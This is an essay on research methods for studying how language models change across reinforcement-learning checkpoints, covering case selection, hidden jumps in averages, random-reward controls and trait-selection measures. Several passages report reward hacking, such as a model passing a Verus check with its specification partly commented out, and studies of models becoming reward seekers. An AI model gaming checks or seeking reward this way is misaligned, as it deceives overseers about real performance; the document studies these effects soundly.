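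The order of exploration and exploitation seems to depend mainly on whether the starting model can already produce acceptable answers, whether its usual approach keeps earning reward, and whether training lasts long enough for a rare alternative to become more common. No study has varied all three in one experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

### One problem that fits either story

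A GSM8K problem shows how easily an example could support either order, exploring first or exploiting first. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year. He bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5, and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. One approach works backwards: 110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, and 100 ÷ 2 = 50. Another starts with the equation 2x + 15 − 5 = 110, where x is the number he baked last year.

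Zhou and Li sampled 64 answers to this question from each of several models. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After Zeng and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, it worked backwards in none of its 64 answers and began with the equation in 53. A backward solution from the base model, printed beside an equation from the trained model, would illustrate a model settling on one approach.

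In the Olmo 3 series, 1 answer worked backwards after imitation, 8 did after learning from pairs of answers, and 6 did after RLVR. Someone could print an equation from the first stage and a backward solution from the last as evidence that the model had learned to explore. Readers couldn't tell from those two transcripts whether the change was real, and the rise from 1 to 6 could easily be chance because the counts are so small.

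Even within a single run, the choice of checkpoints can change which story a problem illustrates. In the advanced mathematics study, at least 32 of the 70 problems that the model had begun to solve after two passes were unsolved again after twenty. For any of these, comparing the base model with the second pass would show discovery, while comparing the second pass with the twentieth would show the loss of an ability. The same is probably true of many Countdown problems, since the average share of first operations found rose from 18 to 54 per cent by step 50 and then fell to 25 per cent by step 275.

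## What a single case can establish

The cookie problem could illustrate opposite stories because both were about what models usually do. A single problem can be better evidence than a benchmark average for claims that don't depend on what is usual. It can prove that something happens, refute a claim that it always or never happens, or expose a faulty grader.

### Claims that need only one case

One transcript from DeepSeek-R1-Zero was enough to prove that a model can write an "aha moment" passage. A claim that a model can do something needs only an authentic record of an example that clearly meets the definition, even if someone read ten thousand answers to find it.

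The search does matter if the claim is that training produced a new ability, because a search also turns up lucky successes and unlucky failures. In that case, researchers should choose the problem first, then sample new answers from both checkpoints. If the early checkpoint fails in all 300 new attempts, its solve rate is probably below 1 per cent. If the late checkpoint succeeds in 40 of 64, its solve rate is probably between 50 and 73 per cent. These results would be strong evidence of a large improvement on this problem, but they wouldn't prove that the early checkpoint could never solve it.

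Refuting a universal claim takes similar care. The fall from 78 to 47 per cent on one AIME question in the study of temporal forgetting is a possible counterexample to the claim that a solve rate never falls once training has raised it. If each figure comes from 64 answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 7,500 comparisons. The study's ten questions and six checkpoints allow 150 such comparisons, so the probability of finding at least one such gap by chance is at most about 2 per cent. The fall is therefore reasonably good evidence against the universal claim, but it is almost no evidence against the weaker claim that solve rates usually keep rising. Anyone testing "models explore early and exploit later" against one case therefore has to decide first whether the claim is about all models or most.

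One clear failure is also enough to prove that a grader has a flaw. *ANCORA* (2026) describes a run in which a model alternated between mathematics problems and tasks in Verus, a tool for proving that programs meet a written specification. The run showed that a program could pass a textual check with part of its specification commented out. To establish a flaw like this, researchers need independent proof that the accepted answer is wrong. They need to know how often the grader accepts such answers only when judging how much of the model's improvement was real. After the researchers made the check stricter and repeated the run, the model improved on Verus again.

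Averages tend to hide flaws in individual answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that average reward combines several behaviours, including writing valid code, meeting the specification, and changing the problem that the verifier checks. Reward could rise because of any of these, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

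### Ten jumps that look like a steady rise

Averages can also misrepresent how learning happens. Suppose a model can't solve any of ten problems at the start of training. From step 50 it solves the first problem every time, from step 100 the second, and so on up to the tenth from step 500. Measured every 50 steps, the average solve rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 per cent, although each problem goes from never solved to always solved in one jump.

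Ten problems that each improved by 10 percentage points every 50 steps would produce the same average. At step 250, however, five problems in the first set would have a solve rate of 100 per cent and the other five a rate of 0, while all ten in the second set would be at 50 per cent. Eight answers to each problem would be enough to tell the sets apart, because the answers to a problem with a 50 per cent solve rate would be all right or all wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

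The average is still the right measure of how many problems the model can be expected to solve, but it can't show whether learning is gradual or sudden. Transcripts from before and after an apparent jump in one problem's solve rate would give a better idea, but only if the jump was real.

### The same dispute in psychology

*Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, traces psychologists' objection to averaging across individuals back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that researchers had to study individual animals. In 1956, the psychologist William Estes made a more general argument. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, he argued that an endless variety of individual curves can produce the same average curve, so averaged data generally can't reveal the form of individual learning.

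Experiments have since shown that the average can be misleading. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, most of the bees that responded at all did so on the second trial, after a single pairing of the signal with the reward. The group curve, however, suggested that bees needed at least three training trials to reach their best performance.

Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, found a similar problem in research on human memory. In a classic experiment, people recall many lists and are not told that one of them repeats. Average recall of the repeated list improves gradually, so psychologists had long concluded that each repetition strengthens the memory a little. Musfeld and Oberauer analysed two experiments with about 300 people each, using a model to estimate when each person started to learn and how fast. Many people never learned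 the list. The others typically started late and then improved faster than the average curve suggested.

Individual curves also have weaknesses. When a person or a model gives one answer at a time, each answer is either right or wrong, so even gradual learning looks like a series of jumps. In *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) examined the risks of relying on individual data as well as the risks of relying on averages. Musfeld and Oberauer reduced the noise by analysing everyone together while allowing each person a different curve.

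Aligning the curves for individual problems at the moment of learning can create a jump in their average even when the model's solve rate never changed. Suppose a model has a constant solve rate of 50 per cent on every problem and answers each one once per checkpoint. If a researcher aligns the problems at their first correct answer, the average will be 0 before that point, 100 per cent at it and 50 per cent afterwards.

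### Hidden jumps in language models

There is good evidence that learning in pretraining is more abrupt than smooth averages suggest. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predicted individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. Across more than 110 training runs, the error on a typical token stayed roughly level, dropped within a limited period, and levelled off again. Different tokens dropped at different times, and the distribution of those times largely accounted for the smooth average. The errors were calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so the drops can't be due to chance in sampling answers. However, the analysis fitted an S-shaped curve to every token, which favours finding a single drop, though the fitted drop could be wide or narrow.

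One token can also depend on several skills, so Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the change in error on each example by the directions in which the weights moved. In a small model trained to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their overall error curves separated the digit positions. Grouping them by the curves for individual directions also picked out examples that required carrying a digit.

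Results for whole tasks can look smoother. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks where performance seemed to jump with model size, and found fluctuating but generally continuous improvement during training. This doesn't rule out jumps on individual questions, because accuracy on a task is an average over many questions. None of these studies measured solve rates during reinforcement learning, where jumps could be more or less common.

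### Four programming problems and a training strategy

A few cases can also suggest a hypothesis, which needs very little evidence as long as someone then tests it on other problems. For example, in *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) picked four problems at random from the 175 in LiveCodeBench V6, a set of competitive programming problems, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only those four with GRPO, sampling eight answers to each.

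Within 60 steps, accuracy on two of the problems rose from 15.6 and 22 per cent to about 80 per cent. On Case 1 it rose only from 12 to 36.7 per cent, and on Case 4 it stayed at 12.5 per cent. The four problems were selected at random, which makes their curves more informative than if they had been chosen for clarity, but four problems give little evidence of how common each kind of curve is.

Lack of reward is a poor explanation for Case 4, because at a solve rate of 12.5 per cent, about two in three groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. The problem may resemble the "unlearnable" ones that Chen, He and Zhao found, on which performance didn't improve even when every group included a correct answer.

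The model learned more slowly when it trained on Case 1 alone than when it trained on all four cases. Zhu, Cai and colleagues infer that practice on the other problems helped. That is plausible, but the comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind, and another seed might have reversed the result. In other single-problem runs, they found that practising one problem had a negligible effect on the rest, except that learning a hard problem could help with other hard ones.

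They concluded that hard problems need concentrated practice with many more attempts. In their two-stage strategy, the model first trains on about 9,000 problems with eight answers to each, then on a shrinking set of the hardest LiveCodeBench V6 problems with 64 answers to each. Their evidence included more than the four curves, since the model also made little progress on problems with low initial accuracy when it trained on all 175.

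They then tested the strategy on five benchmarks and compared it with versions that left out parts of it. The table omits LiveCodeBench V6 because they trained on it in the second stage. The figures are pass@1 scores.

| Reinforcement learning | LiveCode 08–11 | LiveCode V5 | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.2% | 59.4% | 57.8% | 11.5% |
| 9,000 problems only | 67.6% | 68.8% | 59.2% | 10.2% |
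| Hard problems only | 63.6% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 14.2% |
| Both stages | 69.9% | 69.7% | 65.3% | 18.2% |

The full strategy did best on all four, so the hypothesis held up on problems that played no part in suggesting it. But the margins were small. On Codeforces, the 58 per cent relative gain over no reinforcement learning amounts to only about two extra problems out of 33. On the two LiveCode sets, the full strategy beat training on the 9,000 problems by only 2.3 and 0.9 points. Zhu, Cai and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

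The benchmarks test the strategy as a whole. They don't show whether sampling 64 answers instead of eight improved the results, because the second stage also changed the problems and their order. Sampling more answers did speed up learning in training on single problems, but computing limits prevented a broader direct test, so the evidence for that part of the strategy still comes from individual cases.

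### How one patient can show what a treatment does

Doctors and psychologists can draw causal conclusions from a single person by repeatedly starting and stopping a treatment. In an N-of-1 trial, one patient receives a treatment in some periods and a placebo or another treatment in others, in random order. The James Lind Library traces the name to a 1986 McMaster University paper about a trial of the drug theophylline in one patient with poorly controlled asthma. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places randomized N-of-1 trials in its top level of evidence for treatment benefits, alongside systematic reviews of randomized trials.

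Repetition makes the design convincing. If a patient improves after starting a drug once, the illness may have been passing anyway, or something else may have changed that week. Suppose instead that the trial has five pairs of periods, and a coin toss decides which period in each pair includes the drug. If the drug does nothing, the patient has a 1 in 32 chance of doing better on it in all five pairs.

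*Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets standards for such experiments in education. The researcher must control when the treatment changes, and the study must include at least three attempts to show an effect at three different times. Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that the number three is a convention with no formal basis. A baseline followed by one treatment phase doesn't qualify, because a single coincidence could explain the result.

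Withdrawing a treatment can test its effect only if the effect wears off. A child who has learned to read can't return to the baseline, so in such cases researchers start the treatment at different times for different children, behaviours or settings. If each shows improvement only when its own treatment starts, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

Even a carefully designed trial can give a result that depends on the choice of statistical model. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes an experiment on sleep loss and blood glucose with eight periods, each including two nights of recovery. In the planned analysis of one participant, glucose rose by about 1 per cent (p = 0.023). After the researchers adjusted the model, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66).

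### Switching a treatment on and off in a model

A series of checkpoints from one run has no such switching, but it can still show that training as a whole changed the model, because a saved model doesn't change by itself. If the step-50 and step-800 models have clearly different solve rates under identical test conditions, the training between them caused the difference. But the comparison can't show which part of the training caused it. The reward, the mix of problems, the learning rate and the length limit may all have contributed, just as DeepSeek's longer answer limit may have contributed to the spike in "wait".

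To separate these causes, researchers can branch the training. They copy the step-200 checkpoint, then continue some copies with a change, such as a bonus for varied answers, and the others without it. This has an advantage over testing two treatments on one patient, because both treatments start from exactly the same state and no effect has to wear off first. The comparison of Case 1 trained alone and with other problems was such an experiment, but it had too few branches.

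Several branches are necessary because training is random. With three changed and three unchanged branches, the changed branches have a 1 in 20 chance of all outscoring the unchanged ones even if the change does nothing. With four of each, the chance is 1 in 70. Repeating the experiment from steps 400 and 600 would show whether the effect depends on when the change begins.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, measured how much continuations from the same checkpoint differ when only the random draws change. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems, then ran two continuations from an early checkpoint with the same data order and settings. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 answers was correct. On average over three runs, one continuation gained 120 problems and lost 116, while the other gained about 118 and lost about 103.

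The paper calls the first continuation the good one because it gained more problems than the "bad" one. But it also lost more, so its net gain was only 4 problems, compared with 15 for the bad one. The good continuation did have better net results on three test benchmarks. The large number of losses suggests that many of the apparent jumps from unsolved to solved were due to chance.

Researchers can also experiment on a single checkpoint by editing the beginning of an answer and sampling the rest many times. Zhou and Li did this with Countdown by supplying openings that the late model no longer produced. For the subset problem, a team could copy the step-50 answer up to its first dead end, then add "Let me try another method" to half the copies and "Let me continue" to the others. If the solve rates were 70 and 30 per cent, 24 answers per version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

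This would show how the added words affect success from that point in that answer. It wouldn't show that training had taught the model to write them, and the result could be misleading if the model would almost never write them itself. The result would also apply to only one problem. Daza describes how medical researchers combine a series of N-of-1 trials to learn about patients in general. A general claim about models likewise requires repeating the experiment on many problems.

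## How to design a checkpoint study that supports a general claim

Suppose the team from the invented case starts again with the same base model and training recipe, a pool of 1,000 competition problems, and enough computing time for three runs of 800 steps. It still wants to know whether models explore early and exploit later. Most of what went wrong the first time came from decisions the team made after seeing the answers, so this time it makes those decisions beforehand.

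### Turning the caption into a number

Nobody can test the caption until someone decides what to measure. The team is interested in variety across answers, so it could use the chance that two correct answers to the same problem, drawn at random from one checkpoint, use different approaches. Call this chance D. If a checkpoint gives c correct answers, and cⱼ of them use approach j, the estimate is:

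D = 1 − Σ cⱼ(cⱼ − 1) / [c(c − 1)]

In the earlier example, the ten late answers to the subset problem split five, three and two among three approaches. Of the 45 possible pairs, 14 match, so D is 0.69. Unlike a simple count of approaches, D doesn't tend to rise just because the model gets more answers right.

The caption now becomes two predictions. Average D should rise between step 0 and step 100 and fall between step 100 and step 800. The team can use a short pilot run to choose the turning point, as long as it leaves the pilot out of the results.

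The team also has to decide what would count against each prediction. Suppose it treats a change of less than 0.05 as too small to matter. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the later change lies entirely above −0.05, the second prediction has failed. If the interval runs from −0.20 to +0.10, the result is inconclusive. Without a rule like this, the team could describe almost any result as partial support.

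### Drawing the problems

The team first samples 16 answers to each of the 1,000 problems from the starting model. It leaves out problems with a solve rate below 10 per cent, because D needs at least two correct answers. At a solve rate of 5 per cent, 16 attempts would produce that many only about 19 per cent of the time. The team divides the remaining problems into five bands by solve rate (10–30, 30–50, 50–70, 70–90 and above 90 per cent) and draws 40 at random from each.

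A study that leaves out the hardest problems could miss the cases in which models discover something new, because in the chess study, training uncovered good moves mostly on harder puzzles. Researchers who leave those problems out have to state that restriction in their claim.

Bands give every level of difficulty enough problems, but an average over equal bands can misrepresent the pool. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) groups 512 held-out problems by how the base model had answered them and reports gains for each group. The table shows the gains in percentage points after 100 steps of reinforcement learning with two different rewards, one for correct answers and the other for answers that match the model's own most frequent answer.

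| Base model's answers | Problems | Reward for correct answers | Reward for the most frequent answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All correct | 29 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Most frequent answer correct | 280 | +32.7 | +22.3 |
| Most frequent answer wrong | 121 | +49.9 | +18.8 |
| None correct in 32 attempts | 82 | +18.4 | +2.1 |

With the reward for correct answers, the average of the four groups is 25.8 points when they are weighted equally, while the average over all 512 problems is 32.8. Equal weighting gives the 29 easiest problems as much weight as the 280 in the largest group. The team should therefore weight each band by its share of the eligible pool and also report each band separately.

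The study also needs new step-0 answers for the 200 chosen problems. If the answers used to sort the problems were also the baseline, the lowest band would appear to improve because of regression to the mean.

### What to settle before looking

The team saves ten checkpoints, at steps 0, 50 and 100 and then every 100 steps up to 800. It uses the same prompt, temperature, hardware and number format for all of them. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also kept their token limits and stopping rules the same at every checkpoint. A checkpoint that produces longer answers will still reach the token limit more often, so the team should record how many of each checkpoint's answers are cut off.

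The definition of an approach needs the same care. For example, the team must decide whether a recursion written as a table counts as the same approach as one written as a formula. Either decision is defensible, but the team could bias the result by deciding after it has seen which checkpoints use tables. It should write the rule, test it on answers to other problems and then keep it fixed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro chose the thresholds in their definition of an "Aha!" moment on a separate development set for this reason.

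The rule must also cover the judge's failures. When their judge, GPT-4o, gave invalid output or had low confidence, they recorded no reasoning shift. This distorts a trend unless such failures are equally common throughout training. Suppose half of all answers contain a shift at every checkpoint, but the judge fails on 2 per cent of early answers and 10 per cent of late ones. The measured rate would fall from 49 to 45 per cent even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

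### What the study costs

With 200 problems, 10 checkpoints, 3 runs and 16 answers per problem at each checkpoint in each run, the study needs 96,000 answers, a fifth of the number estimated at the start for the larger design. Sorting the pool takes another 16,000 answers.

If an average answer has 2,000 tokens and one GPU generates 2,000 tokens per second, all 112,000 answers take about 31 GPU-hours, or 62 dollars at two dollars an hour. Answers ten times as long would cost ten times as much. Training is far more expensive, since it includes the cost of the updates as well as generating answers. If each step uses 64 problems with eight answers each, three runs generate about 1.2 million answers, and the evaluation adds only about 9 per cent to that number.

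A team with spare money should therefore usually spend it on more runs. Under the assumptions behind the earlier variance formula, this design would estimate the average change in solve rate with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Cutting the 16 answers to four would raise the standard error only to 2.7. The extra answers are still useful here because D depends on correct answers, which are rare on hard problems.

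The three runs also start from identical weights, so any difference between their sampled answers at step 0 shows how much the measurements vary when the model hasn't changed.

### Faking a training run

The team can extend this check to a whole series of checkpoints. It samples 160 answers to each problem from the step-400 model, divides them at random into ten sets of 16, and labels the sets as steps 0 to 800. It then runs the entire analysis on these mislabeled sets, including the search for a good example. Any trend it finds must be noise, because all the answers came from the same model.

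This requires 32,000 answers, but the team can reshuffle them thousands of times to see how large a trend chance usually produces. If the real fall in D is larger than 99 per cent of the false ones, sampling noise is a poor explanation. The shuffled answers don't show how much training runs differ, since they all come from one checkpoint. Noise also depends on the solve rate, so it would help to build a second false history from an early checkpoint.

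Readers should also see some of the false sequences. If they can tell a persuasive story about four transcripts from a single checkpoint, a persuasive story about the real transcripts is weak evidence of how the model learned.

When a team picks the problem with the largest measured rise, part of that rise is usually luck. The team can use the old answers to choose the problem, but to avoid this selection bias it should then sample 16 new answers at each checkpoint and report only those.

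### Hiding the order and matching the answers

People and models that label answers shouldn't know which checkpoint produced them. The team removes the step numbers, mixes answers from all ten checkpoints, and shows them to each rater in a random order. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also randomized the order for their judge, and combined its results across several versions of the prompt. Hiding the checkpoint order rules out raters' expectations as an explanation for the trend, unless they can infer the order from the text.

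Late answers often look different from early ones, so raters may well be able to tell them apart even when the checkpoint is hidden. The team can test this by showing raters 100 pairs, each with one early and one late answer, and asking which is later. Raters who can't tell will usually get between 40 and 60 right. If they get 75 right, the blinding has largely failed, and the team may need to have someone rewrite the solutions in a common format before anyone labels them.

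Changes in answer length and correctness can also create a trend. Suppose the model tries a second method in 10 per cent of short answers and 50 per cent of long ones, and training doesn't change either rate. If the share of long answers rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the overall rate rises from 18 to 38 per cent. Comparing short answers only with short ones, and long only with long, would show no change. Comparing correct answers only with correct ones prevents a higher solve rate from looking like a change in method, and D already includes this comparison.

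However, matching on length can remove part of the change that the team wanted to measure, because trying two methods can make an answer longer. The team should report the rate both with and without matching. If the rate rises overall but not among answers of the same length, readers know that the change came with longer answers, and they can decide whether that counts as exploration.

### Training on a coin toss

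A change may be real and well measured but have little to do with what the reward was for. The team can check this by repeating the training with rewards that carry no information about the answers.

In 2025, University of Washington graduate students and their collaborators trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500. One of the collaborators describes the surprising results in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

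| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|
| A correct answer | +24.6 |
| The model's most frequent answer | +23.2 |
| A correct answer, with only one training example | +21.4 |
| An incorrect answer | +21.2 |
| An answer in the required box | +19.8 |
| Chance | +15.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly two thirds of the gain that correct rewards did. Much of the improvement seems to have come from code-style reasoning that the model already used often, in which it wrote a program as part of its answer and predicted the output without running it. This reasoning rose from about 65 per cent of answers to over 90 per cent during training with spurious rewards, and it was associated with higher accuracy. Other open models, including Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B, did not show the same effect.

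Someone following one problem might have seen the model answer in words early in training and in code later. That change wouldn't show that the model had learned from its successes that programming works, because the run with random rewards could have produced the same two answers.

Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction, even though they are as likely to favour an answer as to count against it, so their effects should roughly cancel. Interconnects attributes the change to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. If the limit is a relative rise of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can reach only 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can reach 100 per cent without hitting the limit. Random updates may therefore tend to strengthen whatever is already common. When the researchers removed clipping, the results fitted this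 explanation.

Later papers disagree about how much memorized data contributes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen benchmark problems. Its tests include a reward randomly set to 1 half the time and one that inverts the correct signal. Interconnects gives a related reason for suspicion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in a benchmark problem change, which could reflect real skill or pretraining on copies of the problems with different numbers.

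*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to shortcuts inside the model that retrieve memorized answers, and locates these shortcuts in particular layers. It treats questions as contaminated if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This is risky, because lucky answers and real learning can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats its training data as uncontaminated because none of it appears in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes entropy and doesn't exploit useful feedback. The model could still have memorized the test set even if the training problems are clean, so memorization and entropy changes could both be part of the explanation.

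The team's random-reward run needs the same clipping and other settings as the main runs. Evaluating it at all ten checkpoints takes 32,000 more answers, or 6,400 if the team evaluates only steps 100 and 800. Suppose D falls by 0.15 with correct rewards and by 0.12 with random ones. The policy has narrowed in both cases, but "exploitation" would be a poor name for most of the narrowing, because random rewards don't favor any approach over another.

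Subtracting 0.12 from 0.15 doesn't give the exact effect of correct feedback, since the two effects may overlap. Random-reward runs also differ from each other, so one of them is only a rough guide. And the comparison should go band by band. In the *Steepest Paths First* table, the reward for correct answers beat the reward for frequent answers by about 10 points on problems where the most frequent answer was already correct, and by 31 where it was wrong. A benchmark of easy problems could make the reward's content look almost irrelevant. (That comparison comes from one seed.)

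### A separate line for every problem and run

Once the team has a value of D for each problem, run and checkpoint, it could average them all and draw one line. That would hide how much the problems differ. A mixed-effects regression estimates the average and the differences together:

D_prt = α + a_p + b_r + c_pr + (β + u_p + v_r + w_pr) x_t + e_prt

- D_prt is the measured variety for problem p in run r at step t.
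- x_t is time, counted from 0 at step 100 to 1 at step 800.
- α is the average level at step 100. The terms a_p, b_r and c_pr are the departures from it for the problem, the run, and that problem in that run.
- β is the average change from step 100 to step 800. The terms u_p, v_r and w_pr are the corresponding departures from that change.
- e_prt is what remains, including sampling noise.

The regression treats the departures as draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates the width of each. Values of D based on many correct answers should get more weight. The first prediction, about the change between steps 0 and 100, needs a separate comparison.

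Noise makes fitted slopes vary more than true ones, so the simpler method of fitting a line to each problem and reporting how much the slopes vary overstates the variation. If the fitted slopes have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each has a standard error of 0.20, the true standard deviation is only √(0.25² − 0.20²) = 0.15. The regression makes this correction automatically.

Suppose the average change in variety is −0.15. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 across problems, variety fell on practically all of them. If the standard deviation is 0.20, variety rose on about 23 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent of changes run from −0.41 to +0.11. The average alone therefore can't show whether variety fell on almost every problem or only on most of them. The team should report both the mean and the standard deviation, and plot the slopes, because two distinct groups of problems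 could have the same mean and standard deviation as one broad group.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs differ. Suppose the average changes in the three runs are −0.05, −0.15 and −0.25. All are negative, but a 95 per cent interval based on the three averages is −0.40 to +0.10. If six runs had the same mean and varied as much, the interval would be −0.26 to −0.04. Three runs are enough when they agree closely, as they would at −0.13, −0.15 and −0.17, where the interval is −0.20 to −0.10. The team should report each run's average so that readers can see how closely the runs agree.

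A straight line also can't show a fall followed by a recovery, so the team should plot the average at every checkpoint alongside the line. For a solve rate, or any other rate close to 0 or 100 per cent, the regression should use log-odds, because the same proportional change in odds moves the percentage much less near either end of the scale.

### Choosing the example to print

Readers still need to see what the change looks like. The team can pick a problem at random or take the one whose estimated slope is nearest the median. It then samples new answers and prints a randomly chosen correct one from each checkpoint. Handpicking the answers would bring back much of the selection effect, even if the problem was chosen by a rule.

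One answer can't show variety, so each transcript needs a count beside it, such as "7 of the 12 correct answers used this approach". It should also appear with a contrary case. If the claim is that variety fell, but it rose on 46 of the 200 problems, the team can pick one of those 46 at random to print and give their number in the caption.

If the subset problem makes the idea unusually easy to follow, the team can still include it and report how it ranks among the 200 problems, for example that variety fell more on it than on 170 of them. Readers can then learn from the example without mistaking it for a typical one.

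### Asking which training pressure caused the change

The regression measures how much behaviour changed, and random rewards show whether the change needed informative feedback, but neither explains why one habit spread and another did not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The paper points out that discussion of how traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people a common way to compare and test them. It also reports verifying the framework on different training pipelines and models.

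Their main concern is misaligned traits. A developer who knows which pressure makes such a trait more common can change that pressure. A team studying exploration could similarly ask whether a habit such as starting with the recursion spreads because it produces more correct answers, because it produces shorter ones, or because it was already common.

A separate paper from the previous month shows how one such calculation works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula that turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can judge from the question and answer alone, it reduces to:

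ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait's score in an answer, T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 40 per cent of answers use the recursion, so s is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. An update multiplies the probability of each recursive answer by 1.3 and of every other answer by 0.8. The covariance of s and ω is 0.4 × 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.12, which equals the rise in T from 0.40 to 0.52.

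For traits measured inside the model, such as the strength of an internal signal, the full equation adds a second term, E[ω Δs], which accounts for changes in the same answer's score when the model is updated.

Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiking" for a trait spreading only because it often appears in rewarded answers. They first demonstrated this in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany low quality became rarer.

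They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. In five versions of the training, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The hint was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. They ran each version with three seeds. To measure how far the model followed bad advice, they gave it 512 questions, each once with one wrong hint and once with another, and compared how often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option with how often it did so when the hint suggested the other.

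The covariance, added up over the updates, closely matched the change they measured directly from separate answers. This match tests only the estimate, because the equation is true by definition for such a trait. By itself, the equation shows that recursive answers gained probability, but not whether they gained it because they were right, short or already common. To separate those explanations, a team has to change one of these factors and hold the others fixed, as Soubki and colleagues did with the accuracy of the hints.

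The estimate would be hard to use on the team's ten checkpoints. If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1 per cent more probable, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more probable, so a few sampled answers could dominate the covariance. Soubki and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing the model before and after each update. A team that wants to use the method has to plan for it before training starts, because checkpoints 100 steps apart will usually be too different.

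### With one run and four checkpoints

Many teams have only one finished run and a few saved checkpoints. With four checkpoints, a team can still draw 50 problems at random and sample eight answers to each at every checkpoint, for a total of 1,600 answers. Sampling the first checkpoint a second time adds 400 answers and shows how large a change noise can produce. With almost no extra work, the team can also define what it is looking for before reading the answers, hide the step numbers and pick its example at random.

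The result might justify a claim such as "In one run, the chance that two correct answers used different approaches fell from 0.52 at step 50 to 0.37 at step 800, averaged over 50 randomly chosen problems, though it rose on 11 of them." A confidence interval for that fall can extend the claim to other problems from the same pool, but no calculation from a single run can show what would happen in another run.

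A team with the resources to study only the subset problem should divide its samples between two checkpoints, for instance 64 answers at step 50 and 64 at step 800. It could then report, for example, that 20 of 64 answers began with the recursion at the first checkpoint and 58 of 64 at the second. This describes what happened on one problem in one run. The general claim that "models learn to exploit" would need all the work described above, on more than one starting model.

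A recent replication attempt shows why the wording of a claim matters. Apollo Research and OpenAI had studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about pleasing whatever grades it. They taught checkpoints from across a training run what the grader and another authority, such as users or the law, each liked, then tracked which one the model preferred to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3's public checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so the original result may still be sound. Both findings are compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning had this effect in the original run, but the Olmo result conflicts with the claim that it has this effect on language models in general.
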